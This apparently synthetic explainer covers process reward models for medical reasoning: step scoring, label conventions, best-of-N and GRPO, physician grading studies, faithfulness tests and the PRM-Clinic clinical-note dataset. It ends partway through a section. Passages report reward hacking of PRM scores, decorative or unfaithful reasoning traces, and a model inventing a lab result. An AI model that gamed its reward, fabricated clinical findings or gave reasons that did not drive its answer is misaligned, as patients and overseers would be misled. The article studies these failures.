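# Step-level process reward models for medical reasoning

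## What a process reward model is and why medicine might need one

A process reward model (PRM) is a language model that scores each step of a written chain of reasoning. An outcome reward model (ORM) gives one score to the whole chain and its answer. Researchers built both to check the output of other language models, first in mathematics and, from about 2024, also in medicine. A model answering a medical question can name the right disease for a bad reason.

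A 46-year-old woman has felt tired and cold for four months. She has gained five kilograms, her skin is dry, her pulse is slow and her ankle reflexes relax late. What is the most likely diagnosis? A language model replies in three steps:

1. Fatigue, feeling cold, weight gain, dry skin and slow reflexes suggest an underactive thyroid.
2. Her thyroid-stimulating hormone (TSH) is 14 mIU/L, well above the normal range, which confirms the suspicion.
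3. The most likely diagnosis is hypothyroidism.

The diagnosis is correct, but the model made up the TSH result, which appears nowhere in the question. A good ORM would still give this reply a high score, because ORMs learn from whether the final answer matches the answer key. A good PRM would give high scores to steps 1 and 3 and a low score to step 2. The difference matters because a clinician who believes step 2 could start treatment based on a blood test that was never done. *MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes a similar test case, in which the reasoning relies on a fabricated tumour-marker result but still reaches the right diagnosis.

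A reasoning trace is the written chain of steps that a model produces before its final answer. A step is a part of the trace that is judged separately, usually a numbered paragraph or a sentence. The policy model writes the traces. Its name comes from reinforcement learning, where a policy is a rule for choosing the next action. A verifier is any model that checks a trace, whether a PRM, an ORM or a general-purpose model instructed to do so.

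### How a PRM learns to score steps

Most PRMs are ordinary language models with a small change of use. Developers place a marker after each step and look at what the model predicts there. For every token in its vocabulary a language model computes a raw number, the logit, and the PRM needs only two of them: the logit for "+" (correct) and the logit for "−" (incorrect). The score of step $i$ is the probability of "+" once all other tokens are left out of account:

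$$r_i = \frac{e^{z_i^{+}}}{e^{z_i^{+}} + e^{z_i^{-}}}$$

If the logits after step 2 of the thyroid trace are 0.6 for "+" and 2.0 for "−", the score is about 0.20. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) point out in *Let's Verify Step by Step* that one pass of the model over the whole trace yields every step's score. Training needs no special method because the verdict is another token. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) instead replace the model's output layer with a small network that produces the score directly, while generative PRMs write their verdict as text.

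Training requires a step label for each step: $y_i = 1$ if the step is correct and $y_i = 0$ if it is not. The model then adjusts its weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss, summed over the $K$ steps of the trace. Yun, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Med-PRM*, write it as

$$L_{\text{PRM}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} \big[\, y_i \ln r_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-r_i) \,\big]$$

Each term is small when the score agrees with the label and grows without limit as the model becomes confidently wrong. For the thyroid trace the sum might look like this:

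| Step | Label | Score | Loss term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Symptoms suggest an underactive thyroid | 1 | 0.95 | −ln 0.95 = 0.05 |
| 2. Invented TSH result | 0 | 0.20 | −ln 0.80 = 0.22 |
| 3. Diagnosis | 1 | 0.90 | −ln 0.90 = 0.11 |
| Total | | | 0.38 |

If the PRM had scored step 2 at 0.90 despite the invented TSH result, that step's term would have been −ln 0.10 = 2.30 and the total loss 2.46, so most of the correction in training would have gone to that one mistake. The ORM's loss has the same form but only one term, because the whole trace gets one label and one score. The diagnosis is right, so the label is 1, and the ORM learns to give the trace a high score despite the invented result. Lightman and colleagues call such traces false positives.

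The label for step 3 depends on the labelling convention. The table gives it a 1 because the diagnosis follows from the symptoms in step 1 without the TSH. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, had annotators find the first major mistake and label that step and all later ones incorrect, so each label records whether the work is sound up to that point. Under that rule, step 3 gets a 0. Lightman and colleagues stopped at the first error and would have left step 3 unlabelled. Zheng and colleagues label every step of a clinical trace because, they argue, clinical errors can spread and occur together. A PRM that gives step 3 a score of 0.90 is therefore right by one convention and wrong by another, so error-detection figures from different papers may not be directly comparable.

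### From step scores to a decision

Comparing whole traces requires combining each trace's step scores into a single score. One option is the minimum, which is 0.20 in the example. Another is the product, 0.95 × 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.17, which Lightman and colleagues interpret as the probability that every step is correct. A third is the final step's score, 0.90, which does not reflect the invented result unless the PRM has learned to lower the scores of steps that follow an error.

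Multiplying step scores penalizes longer traces. Ten steps at 0.95 each give a product of 0.60, while three steps at 0.85 each give 0.61, so the short trace ranks higher even though each of its steps scores lower. Taking the minimum ranks the long trace higher. The two rules often perform alike; Lightman and colleagues solved 78.2% of their test problems with the product and 77.6% with the minimum. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) also tested the maximum, which did badly, and the mean, which did slightly better than the minimum. The paper still chose the minimum because one error invalidates a proof. That argument applies only partly to medicine, because a wrong aside about a drug's mechanism may not affect the diagnosis, while one overlooked allergy can make an otherwise sound treatment plan dangerous. According to *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026), researchers commonly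 use the product for PRMs that classify each step as right or wrong and the minimum for those that output an open-ended number.

With one score per trace, a PRM can choose among many attempts at the same question. In best-of-N, the policy model writes N traces and the system returns the answer of the trace with the highest score. Self-consistency needs no reward model: it returns the most frequent answer among the N traces, which is why many papers call it majority voting. A reward-weighted vote, which papers write as SC+RM, combines the two. Each trace votes for its own answer with a weight equal to its score $r_j$:

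$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[a_j = a]\; r_j$$

Six traces for the thyroid question are enough to make the three methods disagree.

| Answer | Scores of its traces | Votes | Highest score | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 0.20, 0.15, 0.10 | 3 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Hypothyroidism | 0.70, 0.65 | 2 | 0.70 | 1.35 |
| Anaemia | 0.80 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Self-consistency returns depression, best-of-N returns anaemia because one trace was overrated, and the reward-weighted vote returns hypothyroidism. Both kinds of vote assume a way to tell when two answers are the same. Uesato and colleagues note this limit for mathematics, where a program can match strings. In open-ended diagnosis, the vote has to count "hypothyroidism" and "underactive thyroid" as the same answer.

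Real differences are much smaller than in this example, and self-consistency is a hard baseline to beat. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) sampled 256 solutions per problem from a 67-billion-parameter model. On the harder of their two mathematics sets, self-consistency reached 45.4%, best-of-N with their PRM 47.0% and the weighted vote 48.1%. On the easier set, the weighted vote did slightly worse than best-of-N. Lightman and colleagues saw no noticeable gain from weighting. *Hidden States as Early Signals* (2026) compared plain and PRM-weighted votes for two models on two mathematics contests and a set of graduate-level science questions. The effect of weighting ranged from a gain of 2.5 points to a loss of 0.7. A medical PRM therefore needs to beat a plain vote over the same number of samples, because beating a single sampled answer shows little.

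A PRM can also help train the policy model. The simplest way is to use its scores to select training data. Yun and colleagues sample several traces per question, rank them by their minimum step score and fine-tune the policy model only on the top-ranked traces. The scores can also serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, where the model receives a reward after each step instead of only at the end of its answer. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, attribute the difficulty of assigning credit to individual steps to the sparsity of outcome rewards. When Wang, Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with step rewards, its accuracy on grade-school problems rose from 77.9% to 84.1%, compared with 81.8% with rewards from an ORM.

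Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is the reinforcement learning method that most often appears in recent work of this kind. It samples a group of $G$ answers to one question, gives each a reward $r_i$, and compares each reward with the rest of the group. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, give the resulting advantage as

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

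Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. It clips each update so that no single batch changes the model much, and it penalises drift from a reference model. Older methods such as Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) usually need a second network, about as large as the policy, to estimate how good an answer should have been. GRPO uses the group average instead. Suppose that four traces for the thyroid question include a sound one, the one with the invented TSH and two with wrong diagnoses. If the reward depends only on the final answer, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0 and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1, so training reinforces the invented result as much as the sound reasoning. If the reward is instead the minimum step score, say 0.80, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.10, the advantages become +1.71, −0.34, −0.69 and −0.69, and training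 discourages the invented result. In basic GRPO, every token of a trace shares the trace's advantage, so training also discourages the second trace's sound first step. A method must modify GRPO to credit steps separately.

*VeriGate* (2026) also warns that policies trained directly on PRM scores can exploit quirks of the reward model without reasoning any better, a failure known as reward hacking. For instance, if a PRM favoured steps that contain laboratory values, the policy model would learn to supply them. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, observed rapid reward hacking with a PRM trained on human step labels, and milder hacking with one trained without labels.

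### Valid steps and promising steps

So far a step score has meant the probability that the step is valid, meaning true, supported by the case and logically in order. Much of the literature instead uses the term for the probability that the policy model will reach the right answer if it continues from that step. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues define a step's quality as its potential to lead to the correct answer. Zhang and colleagues would reserve the name PRM for models that estimate validity and use "value model" for those that estimate the chance of reaching the right answer.

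The invented TSH result shows how a step's validity differs from its expected success. The step is invalid because it states something false about the patient. Yet a model that continues from "TSH is 14, which confirms the suspicion" will almost always answer hypothyroidism, which is correct, so the step's expected success is close to 1. The fabrication may even raise the chance of a right answer. The opposite happens on hard questions, where a careful first step can list the correct differential diagnosis and a weak model will still reach a wrong answer in nearly every continuation. Yun and colleagues object to success-based labels because such labels penalise sound early steps for what happens later.

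What a PRM learns to predict depends on how its training steps are labeled. Physicians, or a language model acting as a judge, can label whether each step is valid. Rollout labels instead measure expected success, by recording how often continuations sampled from a step reach the known answer, and they cost far less. Zhang and colleagues compared these options in mathematics. They trained one PRM on 860,000 samples with rollout labels, another on the same samples with labels from a judge model, and a third on about 264,000 samples with human labels. They then tested how well each PRM located the first error in a solution and how well it performed in best-of-N selection with eight samples.

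| Source of step labels | Finding the first error (average F1) | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled continuations | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Judge model | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Human annotators | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The two columns rank the models in opposite orders. The gaps in the right-hand column are only about a point and may mean little, but those in the left-hand column are large, and the best-of-N results did not reveal them. Best-of-N counts right answers, so a PRM gets no credit for rejecting a right answer that contains a bad step. Zhang and colleagues also looked separately at the solutions in their error-finding test that had correct answers but flawed steps. The earlier open PRMs they tried found the error in fewer than 40% of these on average, while their own two models found it in 54% and 58%. The thyroid case is a medical example of such a solution, the kind somebody would want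 a PRM to catch.

The two quantities also call for different ways of combining scores. If each score is the probability that a step is valid, it makes sense to take the minimum or the product. If each score forecasts the final outcome, it makes more sense to use the last one, which is based on the most steps, because multiplying the scores would count the same outcome several times. Consistent with this, Zhang and colleagues found that the final-step score worked best for PRMs trained on rollout labels, while the product and the minimum worked better for other PRMs.

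### From mathematics to medicine

In 2022, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind made the first full comparison of feedback on steps and feedback on final answers, using grade-school math word problems. Their PRM learned from 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions. The two kinds of feedback led to similar rates of wrong final answers, but differed more in how often the reasoning was wrong. Among problems with the right answer, models trained by reinforcement learning directly on final answers still made a reasoning error in at least 12% of cases, against 3.8% for the best process-based method. However, the ORM's scores agreed better with the human step labels than with the outcome labels it was trained on. An ORM can evidently learn a good deal about steps without step labels, at least on easy problems.

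Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the comparison in 2023 with harder problems, a stronger model and far more labels. Their dataset, PRM800K, holds about 800,000 human step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. To get more from each label, they mainly showed annotators solutions that the current PRM rated highly but that had a wrong answer. The finished PRM beat both an ORM and majority voting at best-of-N, and its lead grew with N. Because the two reward models had different training sets, the team also ran a smaller experiment with identical data, and the PRM won again. On recent science and mathematics exams, the full-scale PRM chose the right answer for 72.9% of questions, compared with 63.8% for the ORM and 61.3% for majority voting. They left open whether these results would hold outside mathematics.

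Medicine lacks several things that made those experiments possible. A program can't derive whether a slow pulse counts against an overactive thyroid in a particular patient the way it can recompute an equation. That judgement needs medical knowledge, and Yun and colleagues doubt that a model's parameters hold all of it. Some medical texts also have no single correct version to check against. *Process-Supervised Reward Models for Verifying Clinical Note Generation* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) covers one such case, notes written from a conversation between doctor and patient.

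Clinical information is also inherently incomplete. A mathematics problem states everything needed to solve it, but the best next step for a real patient is often to order a test, which doesn't yet resolve the case. Two competent physicians may order different tests and both be right. Labels reflect this. When Zheng and colleagues had physicians independently label the same 5,763 steps, the physicians agreed on 84.7% of them, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.69, which corrects for chance agreement. Mathematics has similar difficulties. Uesato and colleagues discarded about a fifth of their annotations because annotators disagreed too often or found a problem ambiguous.

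Step labels are expensive even when annotators need only school mathematics, and labelling a clinical trace takes a physician's time. Most medical projects have therefore looked for a substitute, such as deliberately inserted errors in correct text, sampled continuations, or a judge model that reads medical documents. Newer work in general reasoning tries to avoid step labels altogether. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewards a verifier only for predicting whether the final answer is right, and its ability to check steps improves as a by-product. Gadetsky and colleagues also remove the answer key, training a PRM on a language model's own predictions of where the first error occurs. This requires no labels, but in medicine such a PRM would inherit the underlying model's errors about disease and treatment.

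Because exam questions come with an answer key, most medical PRM experiments use them. Three sets recur:

- MedQA contains multiple-choice questions in the style of the United States medical licensing examination, with four or five options each.
- MedMCQA draws on Indian postgraduate medical entrance examinations and leans more towards recall of facts.
- DDXPlus describes synthetic patients by their symptoms and history and asks for the diagnosis.

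All three provide answers but no step labels. Small models also have more room to improve on them than large ones do. In the 2025 comparison by Yun and colleagues, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 94% of the four-option MedQA questions correctly, while the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 answered 71% correctly. The medical PRMs from the Wang, Yun and Zheng groups all have about 8 billion parameters.

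## How physicians grade a model's reasoning by hand

Judging whether the reasoning behind a model's exam answer is sound requires a reader with medical training. This reading is slow and less consistent than one might hope. Automated step scoring is meant to reproduce it.

### Nine questions about each kidney patient

Yano, Kakizaki and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evaluation of the Clinical Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, had four nephrologists grade four models on published kidney cases. The nephrologists chose ten cases from 104 candidates by the Delphi method, in which experts vote in rounds until they converge. The team dropped one case because it could not get permission to use it, leaving nine. The models were OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1. The nephrologists graded them on 20 July 2025, so the scores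 describe models from the first half of 2025 and are weak evidence about current ones.

Each case unfolded in three stages, and the model answered nine questions along the way.

| Stage | New information | What the model had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Initial assessment | Main complaint and first findings | 1. Summarise the patient as a medical problem<br>2. Give three differential diagnoses, covering the most likely and those not to miss<br>3. Suggest further questions or physical examinations<br>4. Recommend tests, with their purpose and expected outcome |
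| Diagnostic refinement | Test results | 5. Interpret the results<br>6. Update the diagnosis<br>7. Propose a treatment, with alternatives |
| Evaluation of treatment | Treatments given and what followed | 8. Plan how to monitor benefit and risk<br>9. Say what to do if the patient fails to improve or suddenly changes |

These nine cognitive steps, as Yano and colleagues call them, are much larger than the steps of a trace because each is a complete answer to a set question. At later steps, the model also received test results and treatments from the case, so it had results to interpret at step 5 even if it had planned the wrong tests at step 4.

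The nephrologists worked independently and did not know which model wrote each answer. They gave each answer 0 if it was incorrect, 1 if it was reasonable but suboptimal and 2 if it was correct, giving 9 × 9 × 4 = 324 marks per model. The reported means run up to 8.00, so they are evidently averages of the four graders' summed marks. On that reading, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 7.57 out of 8 points per answer, o3 7.39, DeepSeek-R1 7.13 and Llama 4 Maverick 6.23. The paper reports significant differences from Llama, but the order of the other three may not be meaningful.

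Averaged across the four models, scores were lowest for the first differential diagnosis (6.56) and the treatment plan (6.58), and highest for the summary and the updated diagnosis (both 7.50). The other five steps averaged about 7.1. The models differed on most steps. The clear exception, with a P value of 0.80 in Yano and colleagues' figure, appears to be the summary, which all four did well. Gemini scored 8.00 on interpreting results and on contingency planning, and 7.89 on updating the diagnosis.

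So the models did better at naming a diagnosis once the results were in than at listing the right candidates beforehand. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) describes the same pattern in work by Rao and colleagues, who tested 21 models on 29 standard cases and found that the models tended to settle on one diagnosis too early. The evidence that models plan poorly is weaker. Yano and colleagues write that models "struggle heavily" with planning. In their example, a patient with nephrotic syndrome suddenly developed nocardiosis, a bacterial infection, and the models did not adequately change their treatment plans. Yet the treatment step still earned 82% of the available points, and Gemini got full marks for contingency plans, which are also part of planning.

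Agreement between the graders was low. The paper reports an intraclass correlation of 0.36 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.46). This statistic estimates how much of the variation in marks reflects real differences between answers and how much comes from the graders. The version used, ICC(2,k), describes the average of all $k$ graders, and the Spearman–Brown formula converts it to the reliability of one:

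$$\rho_1 = \frac{\rho_k}{k-(k-1)\rho_k} = \frac{0.36}{4 - 3 \times 0.36} \approx 0.12$$

A single nephrologist's mark therefore said little about how one answer compared with others, perhaps partly because most answers were good. When nearly every answer earns a 2, a few stray 1s are enough to lower the correlation even if the graders usually agree. A PRM learns from individual marks, which are less steady than averages over 81 answers.

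### Seven wrong answers from DeepSeek R1

A second approach is to read the reasoning for errors without scoring it on a scale. In *Medical reasoning in LLMs*, Moëll, Sand Aronsson and Akbar (2025) tested DeepSeek R1 on 100 randomly chosen MedQA questions, and it answered 93 correctly. One author, a practising clinician, then reviewed the reasoning, focusing mainly on the seven wrong answers.

| Case | R1's answer | Expected answer | Type of error | Risk if followed |
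|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newborn with bilious vomiting | Duodenal atresia | Misplaced pancreatic bud | Anchoring on a first impression | High |
| Respiratory failure after surgery | Pulmonary hypertension | Thromboembolism | Took an effect for the cause | Low |
| Acutely blocked leg artery | Surgery | Heparin first | Skipped a step of the protocol | High |
| Porphyria cutanea tarda | Hydroxychloroquine | Phlebotomy | Gave a normal ferritin too much weight | Moderate |
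| Enzyme kinetics | High maximum rate | Low maximum rate | Confused two related enzymes | Low |
| Preterm infant with an open ductus | Surgery | Indomethacin | Misapplied an age limit | Moderate |
| Flushing caused by niacin | Change the drug | Treat the flushing | Pursued unlikely causes | Low |

Several of these traces are correct until near the end. In the blocked artery case, R1 identified the condition, its probable cause and its urgency, but then chose the definitive treatment when the question asked for the next step. A good step label would mark only that late error, whereas an outcome label would mark the whole trace wrong. The newborn case is odder because R1's trace reached the correct option, but R1 then output a different letter.

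Moëll and colleagues acknowledge that a single expert reviewed the reasoning. Their paper also gives conflicting accounts of the same two traces. In the clinician's notes, R1 correctly recognised hexokinase and correctly attributed the flushing to niacin, but in the later error analysis it mistook hexokinase for glucokinase and attributed the flushing to rare tumours. The protocol also focuses the review on wrong answers, because it first compares the final answer with the key and sends the errors to the clinician. Moëll and colleagues call the reasoning in the correct cases sound but report it in much less detail, even though these are the cases where a correct diagnosis would hide an invented test result.

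Wrong answers had longer traces, averaging 8,118 characters against 3,648 for correct ones (p = 0.032). Moëll and colleagues suggest treating longer traces as a sign of lower confidence and those under about 5,000 characters as safer. The link is plausible, but it is based on seven wrong answers, and the threshold comes from the same 100 questions. A correct trace one standard deviation longer than the average correct trace has 5,780 characters, which is over the threshold. Length may also just reflect difficulty, since hard questions tend to lead to both longer traces and more mistakes.

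### The cost of expert reading

Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models*, timed the work. Their benchmark, MedThink-Bench, has 500 difficult questions. For each one, experts counted the reasoning steps they considered necessary and then how many of these appeared in the model's rationale:

$$R = \frac{\text{necessary steps present in the rationale}}{\text{necessary steps}}$$

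Grading by hand took about 62 hours, or over seven minutes per question. GPT-4o-mini did a similar job in 52 minutes for $0.80, and its scores correlated with the experts' at 0.68 to 0.87, depending on the model under test. But it was comparing answers against steps the experts had written, and without those steps the correlation fell to between 0.01 and 0.27. The saving therefore doesn't include the expensive earlier work, in which two physicians annotated every question and a third settled their disagreements.

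Coverage penalises missing steps but not false additions. If the necessary steps in the thyroid case are to recognise the symptom pattern and to name hypothyroidism, the trace with the invented TSH contains both and scores 2/2. Coverage can also differ sharply from accuracy. MedGemma-27B had the best expert score for reasoning, 0.759, but answered 38.4% of the questions correctly, while o3 had the best accuracy, 69.2%, and a lower reasoning score.

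None of these three schemes produces step labels. The physicians who labelled steps for MedPRMBench or checked Med-PRM's labels had that narrower task.

### REACT-AI and its written anchors

A behaviourally anchored rating scale can make graders agree more by describing what they should see at each level. The grader matches the answer to a description instead of forming an overall impression. Agha, Jalil and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Oriented, Behaviorally Anchored Assessment of Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, set out a protocol for such a scale, called REACT-AI. They adapted it from REACT, an instrument for human trainees in urgent care, on which clinician-educators reached a weighted kappa of 0.56.

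| Domain | What graders mark |
|---|---|
| Data gathering | Understanding the presenting problem; history; physical examination; investigations |
| Interpretation | Problem representation; differential diagnosis; justification, including the likeliest diagnosis against the one not to miss |
| Management | Diagnostic strategy; treatment; contingency planning |
| Reflection and metacognition | Recognising uncertainty; awareness of cognitive bias; self-directed learning |

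Graders score each of the 13 items 1 (minimal), 2 (competent) or 3 (proficient). They average the items within each domain, so that the first domain, with four items, doesn't count for more than the others, with three each. They then add the four averages to get a total between 4 and 12. A response with domain averages of 2.50, 2.33, 2.00 and 1.33 totals 8.17, which rescales to (8.17 − 4)/8, or 52 out of 100. A separate measure, the share of incorrect or fabricated statements in each response, should capture errors such as an invented TSH value.

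The study will run six flagship models, including Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, each with and without extended thinking. For two of the six, the extended-thinking condition uses a separate reasoning model. In the first phase, the models answer five new urgent-care cases three times per condition, giving 180 responses, and medical students and five specialists answer the same cases. The case writers drafted seven cases but dropped two because they could not agree unanimously on the ideal answer. Two examiners score every response without knowing its source, and a third steps in when they differ by more than one point on any item. The examiners cannot start until their intraclass correlation on practice cases exceeds 0.85. That may be achievable, because Jiang and colleagues report correlations of 0.53 to 0.64 for IDEA, a scale for doctors' notes, and 0.84 for its revised version,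 although in different studies.

At 15 to 20 minutes per response, one examiner would need 900 to 1,200 hours to score the 3,600 responses planned for the second phase. Language models will score them instead if they first match the human examiners on the 180 responses the examiners scored, with a weighted kappa of at least 0.60 and an intraclass correlation above 0.75. No model will score responses from its own family, and humans will score any item on which the judges miss these thresholds. Agha and colleagues expect the tested models to be weakest at reflection, and expect extended thinking to improve reflection the most. There are no results yet. The team planned to begin scoring in September 2026 and report in winter 2027, when the tested models will be about a year and a half old.

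### Good reasoning on paper and the computation behind it

Agha and colleagues claim only that REACT-AI measures the quality of the written reasoning. It does not measure faithfulness, which is whether that reasoning reflects the computation that produced the answer.

The same limit applies to every step score, whoever gives it. Two models could write the same sound trace, word for word, for the thyroid patient. The first relies on the slow reflexes and the weight gain, and would answer differently without them. The second picks hypothyroidism because exam questions about tired, cold women usually have that answer, and then produces suitable reasons. A nephrologist, a PRM and a prompted judge would all see the same case and the same text, so however expert they are, they have no basis for scoring the two differently. Jiang and colleagues conclude that testing faithfulness requires intervening,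 by changing the trace or the question and seeing whether the answer changes.

In one clinical study, Afolabi and colleagues deleted the steps of a reasoning trace one at a time and counted a step as causal if removing it changed the model's answer. Only about 10% of steps were causal. The study covered three closed models on multiple-choice questions, and a step that matters can still fail this test if another step repeats its content.

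Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, edited the question instead. Six models answered 150 MedQA questions and named the clinical concepts behind each answer. The team then removed one concept at a time from the question and asked again. The answer changed for 23.3% of the concepts, and less often when the original answer was correct (21.2%) than when it was wrong (39.8%). Bolla and colleagues suspect shortcuts, but sound reasoning could produce the same result, because an easy case contains several findings that each point to the right diagnosis, and removing one leaves enough to reach it. Their worked example is a newborn with a heart defect. Two of the three concepts it counts as causal, DiGeorge syndrome and hypoparathyroidism, are the model's conclusions and not findings in the case, so it is also unclear what the team removed from the question.

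Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, editing both questions and traces for 14 models, most of them small. When they changed "acute" to "chronic" in a question about preventing mountain sickness, Llama-3.1-8B still reasoned about the acute form and gave the same drug. Across the eleven models with open weights, 72.9% of such edits neither changed the answer nor showed up in the trace. Two clinicians found the original answer still defensible after 98.5% of the edits they reviewed, but the trace should have reflected the new facts. Accuracy also stayed about the same when the researchers damaged a trace and let the model continue from it, although the model could still see the question and may have solved it afresh.

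Xu and colleagues call a trace decorative if it does not drive the answer, and unfaithful if it also misdescribes what did. A decorative trace can still be medically correct and useful to a clinician checking the answer, and a step score can measure that. But rewarding better steps in a decorative trace could improve the explanation without much changing how the model chooses its diagnosis.

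## Checking clinical notes with a model trained on inserted errors

A team can label steps without paying physicians by starting from a good text and inserting errors into it. The labels cost almost nothing because the team knows where each error is. In December 2024, Wang and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic Health System and the University of Illinois used this method to train a PRM that checks clinical notes written by a language model from doctor-patient conversations. Hospitals already use products that write such notes, known as ambient scribes.

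The PRM covers only the "Assessment and Plan", the part of a note that lists the patient's problems, the doctor's interpretation of them and the next steps. Language models already wrote the patient's history about as well as clinicians did, and examination findings and laboratory values often come directly from the electronic record. The models were weaker at writing the assessment and plan, which contains most of the clinical reasoning.

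Clinical notes have no single correct version, and the reference notes in ACI-BENCH, a public set of 207 dialogues, vary widely in format, style and quality. Wang, Gao and colleagues therefore had a panel of internists agree on a "best practice" format and had Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro write new notes in it (*Adapting Open-Source Large Language Models for Cost-Effective, Expert-Level Clinical Note Generation*, 2024). The PRM project used the Gemini notes as its clean originals.

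### What counts as a step

Each problem heading in a note is a step, partly because insurers and other clinicians rely on the problem list. Each sentence under a heading is also a step. The remaining steps contain no text and only mark where the PRM gives a score. At a completeness step after each problem, the PRM scores whether anything is missing from that problem. At another completeness step after the last problem, it scores whether a whole problem is missing, and at an end-of-note step it rates the note overall.

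Suppose the thyroid patient's doctor suspects hypothyroidism and orders blood tests. A clean note and a damaged copy might look like this:

| Step | Clean note | Damaged note | Label in the damaged note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | Suspected hypothyroidism | Suspected hypothyroidism | + |
| Sentence | Four months of fatigue and feeling cold | Tired and cold for the past four months | + (paraphrase) |
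| Sentence | Order TSH and free T4 | Order some tests | − (unhelpfulness) |
| Sentence | Check cholesterol | Refer to a neurologist for headaches | − (hallucination) |
| Sentence | No treatment until results are back | Removed | No step left to label |
| Problem completeness | | | − (incompleteness) |
| Problem | Follow-up | Follow-up | + |
| Sentence | Return in two weeks | Return in six months | − (factual inaccuracy) |
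| Problem completeness | | | + |
| Note completeness | | | + |
| End of note | | | − |

Every step of the clean note is labeled "+". In a damaged note, a replaced sentence is labeled "−", a removed sentence changes its problem's completeness label to "−", and a removed problem changes the note's completeness label to "−". Any error makes the end-of-note label "−". A vague rewrite changes only the labels for its own sentence and the end of the note. For example, "Order some tests" omits the names of the tests, but the first problem would still count as complete if its treatment sentence had not also been removed.

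### How the team damaged the notes

The error types came from discussions with clinicians who had reviewed model-written notes. A factual inaccuracy changes something the conversation covered, such as replacing "left" with "right" or a one-month follow-up with a six-month one. A hallucination adds something nobody mentioned. An unhelpful sentence is vague, confusing or missing important detail. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote ten errors of each of these types per case, and the physicians on the team inspected them. The team then swapped errors into the notes at random, using each one only once. They created the fourth type, incompleteness, by deleting sentences or whole problems from the notes. Zheng and colleagues later used a finer scheme of 14 error types for MedPRMBench.

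Gemini 1.5 Pro also paraphrased some correct sentences, an average of 2.38 per note with inserted errors. Wang and colleagues wanted more varied wording, but the paraphrases probably also make it harder for a PRM to identify errors by style alone. Gemini wrote the inserted errors but not the original notes, so without paraphrases a PRM could learn to reject any sentence in a slightly different style. The paraphrases come from the same model as the errors but are labeled "+".

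The resulting dataset, PRM-Clinic, contains 9,680 damaged notes and their clean originals, 10,952 notes in total, from 1,272 dialogues. Only 67 of the dialogues come from ACI-BENCH. Gemini generated the other 1,205 from sample medical notes, then wrote new notes from those dialogues. Gemini models therefore wrote the dialogue, clean note, errors and paraphrases for about 95% of the cases. Some of the dialogues were poor. *Process-Supervised Reward Models for Clinical Note Generation* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a version of the same paper with a slightly different title, includes the quality-screening prompt, which warns of dialogues in which a newborn speaks. The best PRM was nevertheless trained on all the dialogues.

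Labels made this way are correct only if the clean notes have no errors of their own. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, checked 45 of ACI-BENCH's reference notes against their transcripts and found an average of 7.1 material discrepancies per note. Wang and colleagues used Gemini's notes, so that figure doesn't apply to their data, but a clean note that already lacks an important fact would still be labeled "+" for completeness. Deleting a sentence can also produce a wrong label, because the same fact may appear elsewhere in the note. Fox and colleagues tried 126 times to remove every trace of a fact from a note, and only 71 attempts passed their checks. The others failed mostly because the fact remained elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally. An assessment and plan is shorter than a full note and may contain less repetition.

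The labels are also too narrow to measure medical soundness. Factual inaccuracies and hallucinations are departures from the conversation, so the PRM learns to judge whether the note reports the visit faithfully. If the doctor prescribes the wrong drug, a sentence that records the prescription correctly is a correct step. The team's published examples include a top-scoring note with a diagnosis of chronic hepatitis C based on a positive antibody test. The antibody test alone can't distinguish a current infection from a past one, which is why the same note also includes an order for an RNA test. Total bilirubin is also listed twice in the note.

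### The product rule and the missing sentence

The team chose between notes by multiplying each note's step scores. This penalizes longer notes, which is a particular problem here because it rewards leaving things out. Five sentences scored 0.9 each multiply to 0.59, while a version with two of those sentences deleted gets 0.73, so the less complete note is chosen.

Completeness steps correct for this if the PRM notices the gap. In one example from Wang and colleagues, a note about a neck strain after a car accident left out a planned MRI scan, and the PRM gave that problem's completeness step 0.11. Suppose the short note above gets the same score for completeness while the full note gets 0.9:

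| Note | Sentence scores multiplied | Completeness score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full, five sentences | 0.9⁵ = 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| Short, three sentences | 0.9³ = 0.73 | 0.11 | 0.08 |

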